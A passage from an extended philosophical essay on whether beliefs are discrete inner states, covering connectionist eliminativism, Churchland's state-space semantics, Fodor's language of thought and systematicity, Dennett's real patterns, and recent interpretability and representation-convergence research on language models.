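Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, tried to answer this argument without finding separate states. He agreed that it must be possible to say which belief caused an action, but thought we can find out by asking what would have happened without the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she had not believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she had not believed that cats have fur. By this test, the belief about the crash was a cause and the belief about cats was not, however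 thoroughly the network in her head mixes them together.

Clark called this position "dog-legged realism" because it has a bend in it. We first establish that someone can have beliefs at all, which for Clark requires grasping the relevant concepts and having a conscious mental life. We use the test only after that, to pick out individual beliefs as causes.

Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* by returning to the Clouseau example. Suppose that the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion, while his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich pointed out that such cases are common, because people often have several reasons for the same conclusion or action.

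Stich's objection succeeds against the simple version of the test, though it is not specific to beliefs. If two people throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the window would have broken without that stone, but that stone still broke it. We settle such cases by tracing what each stone did. For Clouseau, that would mean tracing each belief through the process that led to his conclusion. This requires a way to tell the two beliefs apart inside him, which Clark's test was supposed to make unnecessary.

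Clark later conceded more. According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark denied in his book *Associative Engines* that folk psychology has to treat beliefs as straightforward causes. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argued that to attribute a belief to someone is to comment on the skills and knowledge of the whole person, so nobody should expect to find the belief in some part of her brain. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* also defends the general view that folk psychology puts no substantive constraints on what is inside the head.

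Clark required that anyone with a concept be able to judge that she had misapplied it and be capable of conscious experiences involving it. He meant to exclude cases like a robot that looks up all its reactions in an enormous table. Stich objected that his cat could probably not judge that it had misapplied a concept, yet several members of his family would insist that it has beliefs. He also complained that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people think when only empirical research could establish it. His complaint also applies to propositional modularity. The stories about Henry, Alice and Clouseau are persuasive, but they are philosophers' examples rather than a study of how people use the word "believe".

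### Whether shared weights rule out separate causes

Other critics accepted that beliefs must be able to act separately but argued that they can do so in distributed networks. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, took the eliminativist argument to depend on the idea that when one representation is active, every other representation stored in the same units and connections must be active too. They presented a network as a counterexample.

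A simpler network than theirs shows that this idea is false. It has two input units, two output units and no biases, and its outputs are weighted sums of its inputs. The weights into the first output unit are 3 and 1, those into the second are 4 and 2, and both memories use all four. The input (1, 1) is the cue for what Clouseau remembers about the train, and it gives the correct output, (3 + 1, 4 + 2) = (4, 6). The input (1, −1) is the cue for what he remembers about the hotel, and it gives the correct output, (3 − 1, 4 − 2) = (2, 2).

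Even so, the two memories are separable. A network that remembered only the train would need weights of 2 and 2 for the first output unit and 3 and 3 for the second. A network that remembered only the hotel would need 1 and −1 for each. These sum to the original four weights. When the train cue arrives, the hotel's share of the weights contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to each output, so the hotel memory has no effect on the response. If we subtract the hotel's share, every weight changes, but the network loses only its memory of the hotel and still responds to the train cue with (4, 6). Henry could forget about his keys in the same way, without forgetting anything else.

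The memories separate neatly because their cues are at right angles to each other in activation space. Two input units allow only two such cues, so a third memory would interfere with at least one of the others. In a large trained network, nobody chooses the cues and the units do more than add up their inputs, so the memories may separate imperfectly or not at all. The example shows only that two memories can act separately even when they share every weight.

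The four-weight network also shows that the first condition is ambiguous. Ramsey and colleagues sometimes define distributed encoding as each weight carrying information about many propositions, which is true of this network. They also use a stricter definition, which the network does not meet, on which the representation of a particular proposition cannot be isolated. Only the stricter definition conflicts with propositional modularity, but it already contains most of the conclusion. Defenders of the argument have replied to Forster and Saidel that whatever is causally discrete in a model like theirs is not truly distributed. This reply saves the conditional by relying on the stricter definition, but leaves open whether any network that stores a large number of facts meets it.

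Corbi thinks the argument's mistake is in its account of common sense. A belief explains an action only together with many other beliefs, desires and skills, and if those changed enough, the belief would have a different content and different effects. He concludes that common sense takes beliefs to be only moderately discrete. A network could match this if it consisted of several partly separate modules and could store most new information with small changes. We could then call a representation more or less active, depending on how much the connections that encode it are in use.

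But Ramsey and colleagues had allowed for the background, and their question about Clouseau arises within it. Corbi needs a way to identify the connections that encode the belief about the hotel. His appeal to separate modules does not provide one in Network A, which has only one small hidden layer, though it is more promising for larger networks with more internal structure. He is also right that one network's code could be discrete and still differ from another network's code, so finding separate beliefs would not automatically answer the argument about natural kinds.

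### Large language models and the three conditions

Language models meet the first condition if it means only that each weight helps store many facts. Whether they meet the stricter version is an empirical question, and much recent research on their internals bears on it. Many of their individual units meet the second condition, since they respond to many apparently unrelated things. But directions in a network's activation space may have specific meanings even when its individual units do not, and researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions.

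Language models usually fail the third condition, because the companies that build them are not proposing theories of human memory. A scientist may adopt such a model as a hypothesis about human language or memory, which would meet the condition, but the hypothesis would need its own evidence from human behaviour and brains.

Language models also weaken one of the replies from 1990. Ramsey and colleagues dismissed activation patterns as candidates for beliefs because Network A has only one at a time and loses it when the input changes. Long short-term memory networks, which engineers often used for language before transformers, carry an internal memory forward from word to word. Transformers go further, since they keep activations for all the earlier tokens of a conversation and use them selectively. Philosophers have since applied the argument to long short-term memory networks. They could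 conclude that connectionist cognitive science can do without folk psychology while historians and other scholars keep it as a useful rule of thumb.

Suppose a user tells a language model that the hotel is closed and the train is not running, then asks whether the butler is lying. An experimenter can stop the model from using either statement and see how its answer and intermediate activations change. The question of which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion therefore has a clear meaning for the model, at least for information in the prompt. The question is as hard for facts the model learned in training, which are stored in its weights, as it was for Network A.

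Such experiments provide evidence about what distributed networks can contain. If a language model stores facts in states that researchers can identify, activate and remove one at a time, then a network can learn from examples and spread its information over shared weights, yet still have the separate states that Ramsey and colleagues thought such networks lacked. They conceded that this discovery would damage their argument, and it would matter even though nobody designed the model to resemble a brain. But neither finding such states in a language model nor failing to find them would settle how human brains store beliefs.

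## State-space semantics as a replacement for propositions

Ramsey and colleagues argued that some networks contain no separate beliefs, but they did not say what a network has instead. Paul Churchland did, starting from the picture in his 1981 paper of a sentence as a one-dimensional projection of a richer brain state. There he also imagined people giving up ordinary language for a system whose strings are neither true nor false. His later theory, state-space semantics, uses neural networks to explain what the richer states might be. It holds that the content of a state is its position in activation space relative to other positions.

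### Concepts as regions of activation space

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, was one of Churchland's favourite examples. It learns to pronounce written English. It has 203 input units, which encode seven letters at a time, 80 hidden units, and 26 output units, which encode the sound of the middle letter. Each pattern of activity in the hidden layer is a point in an 80-dimensional space. After training, the points fell into 79 groups, one for each pairing of a letter with a sound. Pairings that sound alike, such as hard "c" and "k", were close together, and the vowels were in a different part of the space from the consonants. Some of this order came from the trainers, because the output code describes sounds by how a speaker makes them.

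For Churchland, a concept is a region like one of these groups, with a prototype, or typical case, near its centre. Thinking is movement through the space. Clark quotes him as writing in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) that cognition is at bottom a matter of activation vectors "being transformed into other such vectors", not of sentences. *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese essay on Churchland's view of theories, gives one of his examples. Someone sees what looks like a bit of string sticking out of a bush, her network moves to its prototype for mice, and she understands that the string is a tail without having to infer one sentence from another.

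Learning changes the weights, which moves the points and so reshapes the space. In *Plato's Camera* (2012), Churchland called a theory a "sculpted activation-space". On this view, an astronomer who gives up Ptolemy for Copernicus gains a differently shaped space for the heavens, as well as replacing some sentences with others.

### Whether two networks can share a concept

People often explain why two strangers act alike by saying that they believe the same thing. A replacement for belief should also let two people be in states with the same, or at least similar, content. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in their 1992 book *Holism* that Churchland's theory does not allow this.

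Churchland illustrated state-space semantics with a space for faces, in which each dimension stands for a feature such as the width of the nose, and faces that look alike are close together. Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. The two spaces must at least have the same dimensions, but to decide whether two dimensions mean the same thing, we would need to know what sameness of meaning is, which is the problem the theory was supposed to avoid. The difficulty looks even worse for networks. A network with 80 hidden units and one with 120 do not have the same number of dimensions, and unit 5 in one has no special connection with unit 5 in the other.

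In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) describe a woman and a man who both have a concept of Nebraska, although only she has heard of Guadalajara. Only her state space has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara, and the theory does not specify how similar their concepts are. If every such difference in belief changes a concept, no two people share any concepts, which Fodor and Lepore thought would make communication and scientific progress impossible.

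Laakso and Cottrell, in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998; fuller version published in 2000), replied that we do not need to match the dimensions. They give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of points within each network, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose that a network with two hidden units places cat at (1, 1), dog at (4, 1) and fish at (1, 5). Another network, with three hidden units, places cat at (0, 4, 8), dog at (6, 10, 11) and fish at (8, 0, 0). The coordinates look unrelated, but the distances do not:

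| Pair | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 9 |
| Cat and fish | 4 | 12 |
| Dog and fish | 5 | 15 |

In the second network, for instance, cat and dog differ by 6, 6 and 3 on the three units, so the distance between them is √(36 + 36 + 9), or 9. Every distance in the second network is three times the corresponding distance in the first, so the two triangles have the same shape. The correlation is 1, the highest possible. But a correlation of 1 does not guarantee the same shape. A network with distances of 5, 6 and 7 would also have a correlation of 1 with the first, although its triangle has a different shape.

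Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in several codes to imitate species with different senses. Networks with the same input code and between three and ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.934. Networks trained on three fairly similar codes correlated above 0.8 in one experiment, but networks trained on two very different codes correlated at only about 0.3 in another. Laakso and Cottrell thought the lower correlation was probably because they had trained those networks for less time.

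These results show that spaces with different dimensions can be compared. They are weaker evidence about whether different minds share concepts, because every network had to learn the same five labels. A network that learns them will usually put reds close to other reds and far from blues, so much of the agreement comes from the task. The two people who think about Nebraska have no trainer teaching them the same labels.

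Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare a brain with a computer model, and they solve it in much the same way. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed comparing distances between patterns, so nobody has to decide which model unit corresponds to which recorded cell. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that this method can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that two systems work by the same mechanism.

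Fodor and Lepore answered that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of his space for faces stand for properties of faces, while each dimension of a network's activation space is only the activity of one unit. They argued that even a working method of matching brain states across brains of different sizes would not show that the matching states have the same content.

Churchland needs a further premise here, and Laakso and Cottrell supply one, that content consists in the relative distances between points. But they could compare two networks only because they knew which colour sample had produced each point. Nothing in the table above determines that a point represents cats, since a network for tasting wine could produce the same three distances. If causes tie a point to cats, a realist can say that the concept of a cat gets its content directly from its causal connection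 with cats. Fodor and Lepore make a similar point about the dimensions of Churchland's space.

Churchland also held that an activation space represents things the way a map does, because the relations among its points correspond to relations in the world. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test this account. A map showing only three towns would fit many different sets of towns, but a detailed map of a whole country would fit almost nowhere else. The wine example may therefore be a problem only for very small spaces.

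### Translating between models

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that word vectors learned from text could be used to solve simple analogies. If we take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images.

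If this is right, we might be able to translate one model's vectors into another's without knowing which vectors correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They gave two models a million passages each, with no passage in common, and trained a translator called vec2vec on the resulting vectors. They trained it to produce vectors that another network could not tell apart from the second model's own, to preserve the relations between vectors, and to return roughly the original when a vector was translated there and back.

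Jha and colleagues compared each translated vector with the second model's own vector for the same passage. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Across twenty pairings of five models, the average similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates between 82 and 100 percent of the time. Six of the pairings were easy because both models are built on BERT, and the correct vector can be found at least 99 percent of the time without translation. In the other fourteen, untranslated vectors were useless for finding the match, but vec2vec found it at least 82 percent of the time. Training was unstable, and they kept the best of several attempts.

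This goes beyond Laakso and Cottrell's result, because vec2vec had no labels showing which points to match. With enough points, the shape of the space alone can determine the matches. But all the models had learned from human writing, so their shared structure may reflect how people write rather than how the world is.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) provides some evidence from human brains as well. The researchers learned vectors from scans of people looking at photographs. They could translate one person's vectors into another's by a rotation, which leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, without knowing which scans went with the same picture. Fodor and Lepore had considered it an open question how creatures with different neurons can be in similar brain states. These results seem to give a partial answer, at least for seeing photographs.

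It is less clear that models converge as they improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić 2026) identifies two problems with the usual measurements. Vectors with more dimensions can score as similar by chance, and researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of another, which favours models with many layers. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to measure how high unrelated representations would score, and counted only similarity above that level, the convergence in measures of overall shape largely disappeared. Models still matched in which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

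Neither problem much affects Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, since their networks had one hidden layer, at most ten hidden units and hundreds of samples. But they defined sameness of content by distances, and having the same nearest neighbours is a much weaker condition. A network that puts cat and dog 3 apart, cat and fish 10 apart, and dog and fish 11 apart has the same nearest neighbours as the two-unit network above, though it puts fish much further from the other animals. If large models match only in their nearest neighbours, Churchland has to accept a looser notion of shared content.

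*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the overall convergence may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues corrected for picking the best layers, so the question remains open. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), trained language models scored 0.612 with each other on one measure of overall similarity, while models with random weights scored 0.864. Models with a common design can therefore score as similar before they have learned anything, so a high score is not by itself evidence of shared concepts.

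*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even genuine convergence would not determine what the shared states represent. Suppose two models each have a state that responds to cows, and also to horses on dark nights. Their agreement would not show whether the state means "cow" and misrepresents the horses, or means "cow or horse on a dark night" and represents them correctly. This is known as the disjunction problem. It affects causal theories of content, such as Fodor's, just as much, so it gives him no advantage over Churchland.

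### Whether geometry can supply negation and truth

A proposition has a negation, which is true exactly when the proposition is false. Distances between concepts define neither truth nor negation. "Cat" may be far from "lorry" without contradicting it. "The train is running" contradicts "the train is not running", but an embedding model that groups texts by subject would put them close together.

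Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity of content cannot replace sameness of content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but if Nixon is in a coma, "Nixon is dead" is false. Explanations of action have the same problem. Someone who wants a diamond will not go to get what she knows is an imitation, even if it is very similar to a diamond.

Jha and colleagues trained a translator on general questions and passages from Wikipedia and applied it to hospital records. For one pair of models, the average cosine similarity was still 0.82, but the correct record was the closest only 1 percent of the time, and on average about 1,400 other records were closer. Hospital records are so alike that a vector can be close to the right one without identifying the patient.

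Churchland could reply that his theory was never meant to provide truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore expected this reply and called it "a pig in a poke" because nobody had said what the theory would explain instead. This is a little unfair, since the theory offers an account of recognition and of learning without language. But a replacement for belief also has to allow for mistakes. If Clouseau missed a train because he was wrong about the timetable, saying that his state was near some other state would not be enough to account for his mistake.

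Regions of state space can supply simple kinds of error and negation. Churchland discussed a network that tells undersea mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. If a rock's echo puts the network in the region for mines, the network has made a mistake, so error depends on what caused the echo as well as on the geometry. Everything outside that region counts as "not a mine". But this account does not explain how to represent "If the hotel is closed, the butler is lying", which someone can accept without accepting either part.

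A language model computes vectors for whole sentences, and these can depend on word order and on words such as "not" and "if". Researchers have also looked for truth directions, which are directions in the model's activation space that separate statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. So activation vectors may be able to represent negation and truth. But a space that did so would still contain propositions, only encoded as vectors, so it would not be an alternative to them.

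### Which side a shared geometry helps

If different networks share a geometry, Churchland has at least part of an answer to Fodor and Lepore. The same finding weakens Ramsey and colleagues' second argument, because it is evidence that networks with different weights can share features that could appear in a psychological law.

It also challenges Churchland's own argument for eliminativism. In a passage that Clark quotes, Churchland inferred that folk psychology is false because neuroscience is unlikely to find "sentences in the head" or anything else that corresponds to individual beliefs and desires. Clark replied that if a network has a distinct region of activation space for a mouse eating sesame seeds, it is hard to see why that region does not correspond to a belief. He doubted that single networks would contain regions for such everyday contents. Still, Churchland cannot infer that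 there are no beliefs from the absence of sentences in the head unless he also rules out regions of this kind.

Fodor and Lepore complain that Churchland seems undecided about whether minds share similar contents or there is no such thing as content. Laakso and Cottrell's method helps him only if he takes the first view, which would make his theory more a revision of the everyday notion of content than an elimination of it.

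A realist would still need more than shared contents. An embedding model produces vectors for "Fish have scales" and "Fish have legs" without accepting either sentence. A match between vectors would at most show which proposition is represented, not whether someone believes, hopes or fears it. The brain scans have the same limitation. Two people looking at the same photograph of a dog may have matching patterns of activity, even if only one of them believes the dog is dangerous.

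## The case that beliefs are real inner states

Realists think beliefs and desires are inner states much like those common sense describes. Jerry Fodor, the best-known realist, argued that beliefs and desires must exist because we predict one another's behavior so successfully by appealing to them. He also proposed that people think in an inner language, which would make each belief a separate state of the kind Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network A.

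### A telephone call from Arizona

In *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, the first chapter of his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, Fodor imagines that a stranger phones him in New York from Arizona and invites him to lecture there the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later he gets off the plane, and the stranger is there to meet him. From the few words he heard on the phone, the stranger worked out what Fodor intended to do, and from that where he would be. The stranger could not have predicted this using physics, even though physicists have an excellent theory of how medium-sized objects move.

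Some philosophers object that the rules behind such predictions are empty. People do not always do what they say they will, since they may be lying or talking in their sleep. We have to add "other things being equal", and the rule then seems to mean only that people do what they say unless they don't. Fodor replies that geologists have the same problem. A meandering river erodes its outside bank unless it freezes or somebody builds a dam, and geologists cannot list every exception in geological terms, but their rule is still informative. This is a good reply, because we could not have used an empty rule to predict that the stranger would be at the airport on time.

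Fodor thought we have nothing to replace explanations that appeal to beliefs and desires. A burnt child may avoid fire by stepping back or by refusing to enter the room, and a description of her movements would miss what these actions have in common. Even utterances of the same word share no acoustic property, which Fodor gave as the reason nobody could build a typewriter that takes dictation. Neural networks now take dictation well, though they usually learn from recordings that people have already transcribed. Fodor admitted in a footnote that a theory might be indispensable and still be false.

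The argument from successful prediction is stronger. If Fodor had named a later flight, the stranger would have come later and still found him. Something in Fodor must therefore have matched what he said and guided him until Tuesday. This is hard to explain if people have nothing like intentions or beliefs. But the argument does not show that each belief is a separate state, since many kinds of inner organisation could have got Fodor onto the right plane.

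### Sentences in the head

Fodor held that a theory of the mind keeps beliefs and desires if it includes states that have content, have causes and effects, and mostly fit the generalisations of common sense. He did not claim to know how many of those generalisations have to be true.

He thought the hardest thing to explain was that thoughts tend to cause other thoughts for which they are good reasons. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed, and that if the hotel is closed, the butler is lying. These beliefs cause him to believe that the butler is lying, and they also support that conclusion. It is not obvious why causes and reasons should match in this way in a physical object such as a brain.

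Fodor proposed a language of thought, a system of inner symbols that combine into sentences. On this view, to believe that the hotel is closed is to have an inner sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box", and to want it to be closed is to have the same sentence in one's "desire box". The boxes stand for the different ways the mind uses a sentence and need not be places in the brain.

Computers show how such a system could reason. A programmer can write a rule that adds the string "Y" whenever the belief box contains the strings "if X then Y" and "X". The machine only compares the shapes of strings, but if the first two strings are true, the one it adds will be true as well. Fodor compared the structure of a symbol to the shape of a key, which determines the locks it will open.

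If people think with sentences stored in the mind, beliefs are as separate as they are ordinarily thought to be. Henry forgets where his car keys are when his mind loses one sentence and keeps the rest. There is also a fact about whether Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train, because each belief is a separate sentence that his mind either used or did not.

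Fodor's motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", meaning that if a thought is a step in a mental process, there has to be a symbol for its content. He did not think that every belief needs its own sentence. Daniel Dennett had described a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early", though nothing in the program expresses this rule. Fodor replied that the program's rules may be built into the way it works, but the positions those rules apply to must be represented explicitly.

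He treated dispositional beliefs more loosely, as dispositions to produce a sentence when it is needed. That works for the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president, which anyone can work out on the spot, but less well for Henry's belief that his keys were in the refrigerator. Nothing else Henry knew implied that they were there, so his mind must have kept some record of it until he forgot.

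### John, Mary and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, gave another argument for inner sentences. They agreed with connectionists that minds contain representations, but held that these must be built from parts according to a syntax. As *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains, the meaning of the whole must also depend on the meanings of the parts. The meaning of "Mary loves John", for example, depends on the meaning of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

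Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this the systematicity of thought. The language of thought hypothesis explains it easily, since both thoughts use the same three symbols and a mind that can combine them in one order can combine them in the other. A network might have one unit for the whole thought that John loves Mary and no unit for the reverse. If minds worked like that, we would expect some people to be able to think one of these thoughts but not the other, just as a tourist who relies on a phrasebook may be able to say one sentence but not another that uses the same words.

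Adding a unit for each word does not solve the problem. If a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on its units for John, loves and Mary, it represents "Mary loves John" by the same pattern.

Critics can reply that inner sentences do not guarantee systematicity either, because a programmer could write a grammar in which only "John" may come before "loves". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore have to assume that the grammar is general, just as a connectionist has to assume that the network was suitably trained. The grammar still explains more, because restricting it to "John" would take an extra rule, whereas a network needs a special arrangement to be systematic at all.

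### Turning the conditional round

A realist can reverse Ramsey and colleagues' argument, starting from the existence of beliefs and concluding that human memory is not a network of the kind they described. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether we are more confident that people have beliefs or that their memories work that way. In 1990 the realist had the stronger case, because people successfully predicted one another's behavior every day, whereas the evidence for the networks came mostly from small models.

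Systematicity is evidence that each thought has parts, but Ramsey and colleagues' argument is about whether stored beliefs are separate from one another. A network might build the thought that John loves Mary out of reusable parts while storing all its information across the same weights. To reject the networks that Ramsey and colleagues described as models of memory, the realist therefore still has to rely on the success of explanations that treat beliefs as separate.

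Both sides also assume that common sense is committed to a particular design of mind. Radu Bogdan argues that this assumption leaves everyday psychology open to elimination by connectionism or vindication by the language of thought. He rejects it because he regards everyday psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not an early theory of what is in their heads.

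### Structure without separate symbols

Connectionists answered Fodor and Pylyshyn by showing that patterns of activation can have structure. Paul Smolensky developed a general method for this. For example, if the vector for John is (1, 2) and the vector for Mary is (3, 1), a network can represent who loves whom with four units. Two units hold the sums of the lover's and the beloved's numbers, and the other two hold the lover's numbers minus the beloved's.

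| Thought | Sums | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 4, 3 | −2, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 4, 3 | 2, −1 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns. To find the lover, we add each sum to the matching difference and halve the result. For the first thought this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for John. None of the four units stands for John or Mary, but the next layer can recover either vector with suitable weights, and the same weights work for any other pair of people.

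McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) sets out Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma for connectionists. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to a language of thought. Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that codes like Smolensky's do not avoid this dilemma, because the symbol for John is not present in the pattern and so cannot cause anything. This seems too strict. If the next layer responds to whoever is the lover, and would respond differently if the lover were Mary, then that part of the thought has an effect even though it has no unit of its own.

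The dilemma matters a good deal to anyone who wants connectionism to replace the language of thought, but less to a realist about belief. A network that implements inner sentences could have beliefs in exactly Fodor's sense. If it only approximates inner sentences, it may still have states with content that cause one another in sensible ways, which is most of what Fodor required.

### What networks do with new combinations

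Results from early networks partly supported Fodor and Pylyshyn. Jeffrey Elman's networks, built around 1990, learned some sentence structure but were much less systematic than people. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow commands such as "walk twice", but taught them "jump" only on its own. The networks nearly always failed on "jump twice".

Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that a network could match people on tests of this kind if they first trained it on a long series of small tasks that each required it to combine words in new ways. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite this result as evidence that large language models have full compositional structure. But the network was small and trained for the purpose. The result shows that a network can learn to be systematic without built-in symbols, but it does not show whether ordinary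 training on text has the same effect.

Some more direct evidence comes from language models. Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2025 work by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers and found that it answered some questions by combining separately stored facts. The model also used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. We would expect this reuse of parts if the model had a language of thought.

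Other findings are less favourable. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". GPT-4, for example, could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, but usually failed to name her son when given her name. The model could represent both facts, and it could reverse such a fact when the fact was in its prompt, so this is not quite a failure of systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. The failure was in what the model had stored in training. A person who stored an inner sentence saying who Cruise's mother is could answer both questions, provided they could retrieve the sentence from either name.

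Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in cases of failure, models may have extremely complex representations that depend heavily on context. Language models would then be systematic over a wide range, but less uniformly than if they used a simple grammar of inner symbols.

### Whether language models meet the realist's conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and focus on two requirements. A model must have internal representations, meaning states that can be true or false of the world, and dispositions to act that are stable enough for its goals to explain what it does. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the right dispositions.

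Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, and when they altered those activations, the model's moves changed to match the altered board.

A sceptic may say that a system trained only on text has no contact with what the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on messages between two islands and learns to imitate them without having seen the things the messages describe. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they point out that cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. They add that a barometer can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other. A model might also form hypotheses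 about what produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. Many current models also take in images, so the objection would not cover them.

Another objection is that models are "stochastic parrots" that merely reproduce statistical patterns, because their training rewards them for predicting the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better if it represented some physics. Prediction and representation are therefore compatible, but only evidence from inside a model can show that it predicts words by representing the world.

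A third group of sceptics attribute the models' success to memorisation. Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, then developed a general method and discarded what it had memorised. Othello-GPT did equally well on games from an opening that researchers had left out of its training. These results refute the claim that such networks can only memorise. However, both networks were small and had a single task, so we cannot infer from them how much a chatbot memorises. Some researchers also think Othello-GPT chooses its moves by applying thousands of narrow rules.

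The evidence about action is more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing text can be a way of acting, and that models sometimes appear to pursue plans. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer after playing the other role. Coding agents now break a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

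They suggest two answers to it. Perhaps each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the variation, and the model does not always say what it believes. The first idea fits goals better than beliefs, since every conversation uses the same weights, and therefore the same stored facts. The second could explain away almost any inconsistency, and would need evidence about the model's internal states to support it.

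### What a vindication has to find

In a 2024 preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein wrote that a model with internal representations and dispositions to act would have a folk psychology. They left this sentence out of the published version's introduction, where they also note that belief may require a model to mark claims as true or false and to use those marks in producing its output. A realist like Fodor does need something like this, because a system can represent a proposition without believing it.

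The realist therefore has to find an inner state that corresponds to the attitude of believing, not just to the content believed. A language model may represent that a hotel is closed because it accepts this, because a user has asked it to suppose so, or because a character in a story says so. If the model has beliefs, something inside it must differ between these cases even though the content is the same, and that difference must affect what the model does next. Desire would require another internal difference that leads the model to try to make the proposition true.

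The model must also have a state that represents the belief's content and distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". This state need not be a single unit or a string of symbols, but its effects must fit what it represents. For example, if an experimenter changed it from "the hotel is closed" to "the hotel is open", the model should stop drawing conclusions that depended on the hotel being closed.

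Finally, the realist must show that the model retains information when it is not using it, and that each item can have its effect, or disappear, without all the others doing so. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code of this kind would undermine their argument. A model could meet these conditions for the information in its prompt but not for the far larger number of facts in its weights.

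## The case that belief does not depend on inner architecture

On the architecture-neutral view, defended by Daniel Dennett and Eric Schwitzgebel among others, discoveries about the inside of a network could not by themselves refute or vindicate folk psychology. They would matter only for what they implied about how the network behaves. Realists and eliminativists, by contrast, both expect discoveries about the brain to settle whether people have beliefs.

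### Dennett's noisy pictures

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compared beliefs to patterns and asked what makes a pattern real. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row was meant to alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to make five black bars. But random noise gave some dots the wrong colour, from 1 percent of them in the clearest picture to 50 percent in the worst.

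Transmitting such a picture by giving the colour of each dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Stating the rule for the bars and then listing the dots that break it may take fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the picture shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

Noise reduces the saving. A simple way to list the exceptions is to number the dots, and each number up to 900 takes 10 bits. A more efficient code does better. If a fraction *p* of the dots break the rule, the shortest list takes on average about

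900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

| Noise | Dots that break the rule | Bits for a numbered list | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

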